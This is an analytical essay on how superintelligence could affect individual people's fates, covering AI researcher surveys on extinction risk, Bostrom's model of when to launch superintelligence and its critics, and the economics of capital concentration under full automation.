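A defender of the all-or-nothing view can answer that superintelligent advisers would make up for slow human brains. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that they would help, but argue that some challenges will come too early. For example, a group might design a pathogen with an AI that is very capable but not yet superintelligent. Other problems get harder to solve with time. Rival governments might agree now to share power later, because none of them knows who will be ahead, but once one of them has won, it has much less reason to agree.

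These arguments show plausible routes to the futures in the middle, but not how likely those futures are. Someone who gives a 95% chance to a takeover by misaligned AI could accept all of these arguments and still devote nearly all her effort to alignment. She could also object that some of the other challenges are all or nothing too, since a permanent dictatorship might waste almost as much of the future as a hostile AI would.

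Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as "nothing". A future in which an AI keeps eight billion people comfortable on Earth until they die of old age is worth almost nothing compared with everything that a civilisation spread across many galaxies might achieve, but it gives the nurse forty or fifty good years. The all-or-nothing view is therefore much more plausible about the value of humanity's whole future than about the life of someone alive today. For the nurse, rule by a few, inequality and mild AI rule are all real alternatives to death and paradise.

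### Variance between futures and within them

In terms of the scores introduced above, the all-or-nothing view says that nearly all the variance in how well a life goes lies between futures. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, gives this claim an exact form. Let *V* be the score of a randomly chosen person and *F* the future that arrives. Then

Var(*V*) = Var(E[*V* | *F*]) + E[Var(*V* | *F*)]

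where E stands for an average. The term Var(E[*V* | *F*]) is the variance between futures, which comes from differences in their average scores. The term E[Var(*V* | *F*)] is the variance within futures, which comes from differences between people who live in the same one.

The following example is invented, and its probabilities are not forecasts.

| Future | Probability | Score for 99% of people | Score for the other 1% | Average score |
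|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated | 30% | 10 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Shared | 50% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The average over all three futures is 33.27. The variance between them is 0.2 × (0 − 33.27)² + 0.3 × (10.9 − 33.27)² + 0.5 × (60 − 33.27)², which is about 729. People's scores differ from each other only in the concentrated future. The variance there is 0.01 × 0.99 × (100 − 10)², or about 80, and since that future has a 30% chance, it contributes about 24. The total variance is about 753, so about 97% of it comes from which future arrives.

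Now suppose that the top 1% in the concentrated future score 10,000 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged. The variance between futures rises to about 1,460 and the variance within them to about 296,000, so over 99% of the variance now lies within futures. The two parts are equal when the top 1% score about 490, at which point their lives go 49 times as well as everyone else's.

Whether a top score of 100 or 10,000 is more realistic depends on how much wealth improves a life. Suppose that each person in the top 1% owns a million times as much as each person in the other 99%, who score 10. If every tenfold increase in wealth adds 15 points, the top 1% score 90 points more, or 100. If a life gets better in direct proportion to wealth, they score ten million. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of each future and on who would own what, and still disagree about whether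 a person's fate is mostly shared.

One person can use only so much food and housing, and a healthy person gains nothing by spending more on cures. But with advanced technology, resources might also buy a far longer life or a larger mind, and it isn't obvious at what point more of either would stop adding value.

Variance is also a poor guide for some people because it gives a lot of weight to rare extremes. If the nurse is sure that she won't be in the top 1%, she faces a score of 0, 10 or 60 in both versions of the example, and she is uncertain only about which future will arrive. Raising the top score to 10,000 increases the average over all futures from 33 to 63 without changing any of her possible scores.

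The example also leaves out any outcome worse than catastrophe. A long life under a cruel ruler, for instance, might score below zero. This would add to the variance between futures if everyone suffered equally, and also to the variance within futures if the ruler singled out particular groups.

### What AI researchers expect

The most useful source for estimates that people actually hold is a series of surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The newest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they had 1,580 respondents.

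For one question, survey respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round. In the 2024 round, the average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. AI Impacts combined 1,489 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

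The median had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%, but the average had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump this much without a large change in opinion. The question also combines two of the six futures, extinction and permanent disempowerment. Extinction would kill the nurse, but disempowerment might leave her alive and even comfortable, so the 18.3% does not estimate her chance of dying.

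Another question in the series also covers good outcomes. Respondents suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divide 100% among five options for how positive or negative its overall effect on humanity would be in the long run. The table gives the 2023 results from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2,704 responses) and the 2016 results from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It also includes an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?"

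| Long-run effect on humanity | 2012–13, average | 2016, median | 2023, median | 2023, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 28% | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The 2012–13 figures are mainly of historical interest, because Müller and Bostrom had only 170 respondents and defined high-level machine intelligence less strictly, as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The differences between their groups are more instructive than the total. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, while respondents from the 100 most cited AI authors put it at 8%. The conference group's higher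 response rate, 65% compared with 29%, pulled the overall figure up.

In 2023, researchers on average gave a 52% chance to the two good options and 27% to the two bad ones. Individual researchers were unsure as well. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The wording of a question clearly affects the answer. In the same 2023 survey, researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 9%, but gave extinction or severe disempowerment 16.2% when they considered it alone. Some may have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad", and having to divide 100% among five options may have lowered the figure for the worst one. Questions about timing have the same problem. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply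 than people by 2042, but put the even-chance date for full automation of all occupations at 2098. Portfolio reports that the organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

The estimates also depend on who is surveyed. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, audience members gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias in expert surveys, which may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

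Two polls from 2026 are more recent but less informative about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 42% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect. The survey, conducted in April and May 2026, asked only about the United States over the next 20 years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October. About 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long term, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. With a sample that small, the margin of error on the largest figure is nearly ten points, even if Cybernews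 chose the people at random.

The long-run questions are all about humanity as a whole, so they measure only the shared outcome. A researcher could answer "on balance good" while expecting a world in which 1% of people own almost everything. The best clue to what researchers think about individual fates comes from another part of the 2024 survey, which asked how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserve. Portfolio reports that between 69% and 72% of respondents thought authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents may have been more concerned about inequality because they think it more likely than a takeover by AI, not because they think it would be worse.

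## Survival and length of life: why the old and the young face different odds

How long people can wait for a safer superintelligence depends on their age and health. A healthy 30-year-old can wait ten years, but an 85-year-old patient would probably die first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how much risk of extinction is worth taking for the chance of a far longer life, and how long people should wait for that risk to fall.

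Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist anyway, not on people it might bring into existence. Writers such as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they expect it to kill everyone. Bostrom replies that everyone alive will die without it too, and that 170,000 people already die every day. He therefore rejects the common comparison between developing advanced AI and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because a patient who refuses the operation is still ill.

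### Where the 97% comes from

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, though about 7% would die within the first century and half within 970 years. He considers the estimate conservative, partly because it leaves out uploading, which could extend life much further.

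Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence now kills everyone. Launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch, and both must be positive. At a constant death rate *m*, a person can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and life after a successful launch is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. The condition holds exactly when (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀.

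If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the limit rises from 97% to nearly 99%. If medicine adds only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the limit is 33% when life is no better than now and 93% when it is ten times as good.

### How long to wait

Few people think the only choices are to launch now or never, and Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. The risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as researchers make AI safer, while people go on dying at the rate *m*₀. The best time to launch is when the risk first drops below (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. If it halves every year, the threshold is about 3%, but a starting risk of 20% reaches that level in only 2.6 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting helps so little that one should launch at any risk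 below about 69%. The longest waits therefore come when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

These results assume that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Many people don't feel that way, and economists often discount future benefits by a few per cent a year. With a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the ordinary 40 years as about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one.

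Bostrom also considers risk aversion. Ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would live for 1,390, and few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. He models this by making the value of a life proportional to its discounted length and quality raised to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies in health economics.

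Each row in the table below adds one assumption to the row above. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the break-even risks follow from its formulas.

| Assumption | Break-even risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait if a 50% risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if a 50% risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years | None |
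| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | None |
| Risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The last column shows how easily some of the answers change. If the chance of extinction is 50% and progress on safety is slow, a person should either launch today or wait 29 years, depending on how much she cares about the distant future.

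Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers could study the real system and get its help. In his illustration, the risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year, before progress slows. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best pause ranges from zero to 16 months across his eight scenarios. He also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, and finds that using the results to decide when to deploy works better than fixing a date in advance. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry to build AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. The case for hurrying depends on this rapid early progress, which Bostrom assumes and no one has measured.

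### One launch date, two people

In this invented example, launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and waiting five years would cut the risk to 10%. One of the nurse's patients is in her mid-eighties and has an 8% chance of dying each year. One of the nurse's colleagues is about thirty and has a 0.1% chance.

If the launch happens today, both have an 80% chance of reaching the good outcome. If it happens in five years, the patient first has to survive until then, and her chance of doing so is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. She then faces the 10% risk, so her overall chance is about 60%. The colleague is almost certain to live another five years, so her chance is about 90%. Waiting lowers the patient's chance by 20 percentage points and raises the colleague's by ten. The launch is a single event for the whole world, so they can't each choose their own date.

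The two options are equally good for someone with a yearly death rate of about 2.3%, which is typical of people in their early seventies in rich countries. The forty-year-old nurse's rate is well below that, and so are most people's.

This majority doesn't appear in Bostrom's main models because they use the same death rate of 2.5% a year for everyone. That rate gives the right life expectancy but too many deaths in the early years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, in a world of about 8.2 billion people, works out at less than 0.8% a year. Over five years, nearly 12% of people die in the model, compared with under 4% at the actual rate. In the example above, someone with the model's death rate does very slightly better with an immediate launch, but a person chosen at random from the real population has about an 87% chance of survival if the world waits and 80% if it doesn't.

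This also affects the best time to launch. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the model's threshold for launching is about 19%, but at today's death rate it would be about 6%. The mismatch matters less for waits of many decades, because most people now alive would be dead by then in either case. For waits of a few years, which Bostrom mostly favours, the average person has more reason to wait than his tables suggest.

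The launch could also be delayed repeatedly at the expense of people close to death. Bostrom describes a situation in which the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, so they have good reason to wait a few decades. By then others have taken their place and have the same reason to wait again. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, and is more worried about a single dominant company or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

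### The sick, the poor and four ways to count a life

A young person with a fatal disease is in the same position as the patient. Poverty affects the calculation differently, through the weights *q*₀ and *q*₁. Someone whose present life is miserable loses less if the launch goes wrong and gains more if it goes right, so Bostrom argues that she could rationally accept a higher risk than someone who is comfortable. Poor people also tend to die earlier. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The difference in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that a gap remains.

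Many philosophers are prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off and also gain most from an early launch, prioritarians should want to launch sooner than people who weigh everyone's interests equally. But whether an old person counts as worse off depends on how one counts the years of a life, and Bostrom considers four ways of doing so.

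| What makes a person better off | Who counts as worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to live | The old and the dying | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, people around 80 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, with little gain after that (the "full cup" view) | The young, who may not get there | Much later |

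He rejects the second view, that people have a stronger claim to help if they have lived fewer years so far. Suppose a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let its recipient live to 50. It seems wrong that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim just because he is younger now. Comparing the total years each would live without the drug avoids this problem, since both would die at 30. It also explains why many people would save a child before a pensioner when both would otherwise die today.

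Under the third method, people around 80 do worst because centenarians have already outlived most people and children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. Poor countries are harder to assess because many infants die there, which shortens newborns' expected total lifespan.

The "full cup" view has the most support in everyday thinking. We grieve differently for someone who dies at 90 than for someone who dies at 30, and often say the older person had a full life. Bostrom argues that this intuition confuses age with the illness, loneliness and dependence that now come with it. If a treatment restored a 90-year-old to youthful health, among friends who could also expect to live for centuries, he sees no reason why her next year should be worth less than anyone else's. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at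 most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life after 70 has value even in poor conditions, but it is little help in judging whether a nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as a ninetieth.

### Does 97% mean an acceptable risk?

Bostrom says it would be highly misleading to read the 97% as an acceptable risk. In replies to critics, he has explained that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy under its assumptions, and leaves out risk aversion and who gains and who loses. He describes the formula accurately, but the paper's abstract states that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which goes further than a claim about averages. The popular economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced that sentence in a 2026 post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, so some readers probably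 saw the argument in its boldest form.

One objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of the population that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch would pass the test. Most people would call it mass murder. Anyone who cares at all about later generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because the first launch would at least leave survivors who can have children.

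Bostrom replies that actively killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match. He adds that the deal would leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some egalitarians object to even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral principles that aren't in the model. This supports the critics' view that average life expectancy can't settle whether a risk is acceptable.

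Another problem is that the weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ are always positive, so the model leaves out lives worse than death. Someone living under a cruel ruler, for example, might prefer 40 years to 1,400.

### Children, future people and consent

The surgery comparison understates what a parent has to lose, because her children would survive her death in surgery but would die with her in an AI catastrophe. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis of extinction risk, draws the same distinction. People who aren't purely selfish can partly offset their own death by having children, but that doesn't help against extinction.

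Bostrom thinks that love for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. This argument applies only to people who already exist. It leaves out the children a thirty-year-old hopes to have and the wish for humanity to continue.

Even a modest concern for future people would change the timing a great deal. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait that maximizes life expectancy in Bostrom's first timing model is about eight months, and the risk at launch is nearly 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost eleven years by the same formula, and the risk would fall to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum, so a small sacrifice greatly reduces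 the risk of extinction.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He thinks readers will take away a case for racing ahead, which Bostrom can disown by pointing to his stated restriction to existing people. Häggström finds that restriction especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

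Bostrom has answered similar complaints from others. He regards the person-affecting view as one part of a plausible ethics, not the whole truth, and thinks philosophers should work out what each part implies. Several of his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which also counts future people. He also thinks governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people. The paper says that its analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy, and it lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as research moving to military programmes or a temporary ban becoming permanent.

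Häggström also objects that the models count people's well-being but ignore most of what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey to support this, and their willingness would probably depend on their age. He also points out that Bostrom assumes a 95% risk could be worth taking immediately in some cases. Bostrom's paper does include such a case, but in that case safety research makes no progress and distant years count as much as near ones.

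Häggström's point about consent doesn't depend on those numbers. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before launching a superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Surgeons need a competent adult's consent even when an operation would raise her life expectancy, and she may refuse for reasons a doctor finds foolish. But a single launch affects everybody, so the decision can't respect the wishes of both those who refuse and those who want to go ahead. A vote would at least make the conflict between the patient and her colleague visible, although the young would usually win it.

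### Would everyone get the treatment?

In Bostrom's models, everyone's death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds. But a person might have only some chance of getting the treatment, and otherwise live out her ordinary 40 years. If her chance is 10%, launching now raises her life expectancy only if the risk of extinction is below 77%. If her chance is 1%, the limit is 25%. With a 10% chance and a 3% discount rate, the limit is about 7%. If she has no chance of treatment and gains nothing else from superintelligence, any risk of extinction makes her worse off.

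Past medical advances have spread unevenly. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but people kept catching the disease until 1977. Combination drugs made HIV manageable in rich countries from 1996, but at the end of 2003, only about 400,000 of the roughly six million people who needed them in poorer countries were taking them. A year after COVID-19 vaccination began, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

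HIV drugs give grounds for hope that rejuvenation treatments could become widely available. Competition from generic manufacturers brought the drugs' price down from over $10,000 a year to under $100, donors paid for much of the supply, and more than 30 million people now take them. Rejuvenation could follow the same course, perhaps faster if AI also ran the factories. Governments would have a financial reason to provide it, since healthy people need less hospital care. But a treatment that required repeated, personalised procedures would be harder to distribute than a pill, and millions died waiting for the HIV drugs.

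Bostrom doubts that medicines arriving shortly before superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because they would have to go through clinical trials and then be scaled up worldwide. His models include no such delay after the launch of superintelligence, although manufacturing and delivery would still take time.

Delays in delivering the treatment do the most harm to the people with the most to gain from an early launch. If the treatment takes ten years to reach the 85-year-old patient, and her yearly risk of dying stays at 8%, her chance of benefiting from a launch today falls from 80% to about 35%. Her colleague's chance falls only to 79%. A poor person of the patient's age would probably wait even longer, while facing the same 20% risk of extinction as everyone else.

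## Income and ownership when human work is no longer needed

Most people get their income from work, and their income largely decides what treatments, housing and security they can buy. All the income in an economy goes either to workers, as wages, or to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, land and company shares. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, puts the workers' share at about 60% over several centuries. The ability to work is therefore valuable even to someone with no savings.

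Full automation could destroy most of that value. If a robot could do a night shift on a hospital ward for $10, no hospital would pay the nurse more than $10 for it, unless patients insisted on a human. Her wages would no longer cover her rent, and she would depend on what she owned and what other people gave her.

### Do machines replace workers or help them?

Machines have taken over countless tasks since the Industrial Revolution, yet workers have kept most of the income. Economists often study this puzzle with the CES production function, which describes how capital (*K*) and labour (*L*) combine to produce output (*Y*):

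*Y* = (*aK*ᵖ + (1 − *a*)*L*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". The weight *a* reflects the importance of capital, and *p* equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2% more capital per worker, σ is 2. Assuming that machines and workers each earn what one more of them would add to output, capital's share of income is

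*aK*ᵖ / (*aK*ᵖ + (1 − *a*)*L*ᵖ)

Suppose *a* is one third and *K* and *L* both start at 1, so capital gets a third of all income. Capital per worker then rises 100-fold. If σ is 2, *p* is 0.5 and 100ᵖ is 10, so capital's share rises to (10/3)/(10/3 + 2/3), or about 83%. If σ is 0.5, *p* is −1 and 100ᵖ is 0.01, so capital's share falls to about 0.5%.

| After a 100-fold rise in capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
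|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| Output, compared with before | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | 16 times |
| Wage per worker | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 4 times |
| Total income of capital owners | 0.02 times | 4.6 times | 40 times |

When σ is 0.5, the owners have a hundred times as many machines but earn 98% less from them, because there aren't enough people to run them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare such owners to people who own the only oases in a desert. Each can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes almost worthless.

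Wages rise in every column of the table, even where the workers' share of income falls by three quarters, so a falling share needn't mean falling pay. But in all three cases people still do some work that machines can't fully replace. Under full automation, a worker can't earn more than it costs to run the machine that could do her job, and her wage falls as that machine gets cheaper.

Bond and Kremens (2024) report in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* that most estimates of σ lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Trammell and Patel add that inventors mostly try to save labour. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, it would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% more efficient as from doing the same for the workers. Inventors' preference for saving labour therefore suggests that people are still the scarce input. This is good evidence about machines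 that needed people to run them, but we can't infer much from it about machines that run without people.

### How inequality could compound

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, inequality tends to keep growing until wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because whenever the rich built more factories, each factory earned less and workers earned more. They expect him to be right about the future, because full automation would remove this correction.

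Wealth is already much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

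People hold different mixes of assets. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots or run data centres. Trammell and Patel think the income coefficient might settle at 0.95 if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return.

They expect people to do neither. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and two families start equally rich. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other 80%, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 16% a year. The thriftier family is 2.4 times as rich as the other after 50 years and 5.5 times after a century.

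Large investors can also buy assets that small ones can't, such as stakes in young private companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. If a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to pay for a stock-market listing to reach everyone else's savings. AI might help small savers pool their money and get better returns, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would close completely.

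Inheritance would matter more too. At present, a young person without family money can retire on what she saves from her wages. Without wages, her wealth would depend on how much her parents passed on to her, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a world with this technology would probably have cured ageing, so few people would inherit anything. But that would hardly help people who start with nothing, because the first owners would keep their fortunes.

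Poor countries would face a similar problem. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they have many workers who become much more productive once they get modern equipment and methods. If robots could do the same work anywhere, a large workforce would no longer attract investment, and each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil and minerals might help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

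Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be worldwide because investors could so easily shift their investment to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she puts all her new investment in the other country, and capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much there as in the first country after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year.

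### Would capital take everything?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht thinks it would be much harder for capital's share of income to reach 100% than to rise. Investors add machines only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because each new model makes the last one obsolete. If it loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a further 3%, every additional machine has to earn 33% of its price a year, no matter how many machines already exist. Once returns fall below that, the stock of machines stops growing. Capital's share might stop at 70% or 80%, and people would still earn wages.

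If output rose tenfold while the workers' share fell from 60% to 30%, average pay would rise fivefold, assuming the number of workers stayed the same, which would make a large difference to someone without savings.

But Albrecht's argument rests on a formula in which the weight of capital stays the same. Automation can also raise that weight by transferring tasks from people to machines, and then capital's share can approach 100% even if σ is below 1. Bond and Kremens model this process. In their model, a fraction θ of the remaining human tasks passes to machines each year. Capital's share goes to 100% if

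θ > (1 − σ)(*A* − δ − *d*)

where *A* is the yearly output of a unit of capital once machines do everything, δ is the rate at which the owners' capital wears out, and *d* is the rate at which people discount the future. The condition describes a race. When owners accumulate more capital, the tasks that still need people become more valuable, which raises wages. When automation advances, fewer such tasks remain. Workers gain from moderate automation but lose ground to owners if it goes too fast.

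Using data for 1970 to 2019 and setting σ at 0.5, Bond and Kremens estimate that the rate of automation, θ, was about 0.9% a year and that the threshold was at least 2.4%. They conclude that automation is currently too slow for capital to take over. However, automation about three times as fast would reach that lower bound, and the data end before today's AI systems existed.

The model also gives workers worse access to investments than owners. Bond and Kremens put the difference in returns at 1% to 3% a year after allowing for risk. If the difference is 2%, their rough estimate of how strongly consumption responds to returns implies that owners' consumption would grow about one percentage point a year faster than workers' once capital had taken over. The ratio between them would double every 70 years and, if growth lasted long enough, would increase about a millionfold over the 1,400 years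 that people could expect to live in Bostrom's model.

Albrecht also objects that the proposed tax would lead savers to build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines to use would earn less. A worldwide agreement could stop investors from moving their money abroad but not from spending it instead of investing it. This objection is strong while people live mainly on wages, but it weakens as wages shrink, because someone who lives on payments funded by the tax has little pay left to lose. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth. In a later note they add that a flat tax on consumption, shared out equally, would avoid this slowdown but wouldn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

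Bond and Kremens compare taxing capital with deliberately slowing automation, and find that the tax does less damage. If a government wants to guarantee workers 20% of national income, their formulas give growth of about 1.3% a year with the tax and 0.4% with slower automation, using their estimates and the lowest value of *A* that fits the data.

### The "permanent underclass"

Some people in Silicon Valley now talk about having only a few years left to "escape the permanent underclass". The idea comes partly from Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024). Laine observed that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Samuel Langley had generous funding to build an aeroplane, but lost to the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop. Talented people are rare and hard for investors to recognise, and many care about more than pay.

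AI removes these obstacles because anyone who could afford enough computers could run thousands of copies of the best AI researcher. Money would then buy results more reliably than ever, and people without it would lose the usual routes to the top, such as starting a company or making a scientific discovery. Laine also cites *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality came only from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. He therefore expects those who have capital when AI replaces labour to keep their advantage permanently.

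Laine did not predict that everyone else would be poor. He calculated that once the wealth of American billionaires had doubled 16 times, giving 1% of it to people abroad would provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. He was more worried that society would stop changing and that states would lose their reasons to look after people. In the discussion below the essay, he wrote that he wasn't really interested in whether anyone should save for AGI.

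Others treated the essay as a deadline for getting rich. By the spring of 2026 the idea had reached the *New York Times*, where Jasmine Sun wrote that most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass (her essay was republished by CuencaHighLife). She also called creating one a policy choice.

In January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to the fear that people have only a few years left to secure their wealth. His essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, was written for well-off people who feared that only future oligarchs would live well. He thinks oligarchs would take everything only in a narrow range of possible futures between annihilation and unlimited plenty, and that even then a little charity would leave everyone else rich.

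In a follow-up, *Open Thread 415*, he calculated that if the economy grows 100-fold, someone with $25,000 in the stock market now would have $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are today if the rich gave away 1% of all wealth, because that 1% would equal everything people own now. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. For comparison, Americans currently redistribute about 25% of income through government and 2% through charity.

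The first calculation assumes that the person's shares grow as fast as the economy. They might not, because much of the growth could go to private start-ups she can't invest in. Even if her shares captured only a tenth of the growth, she would have $250,000.

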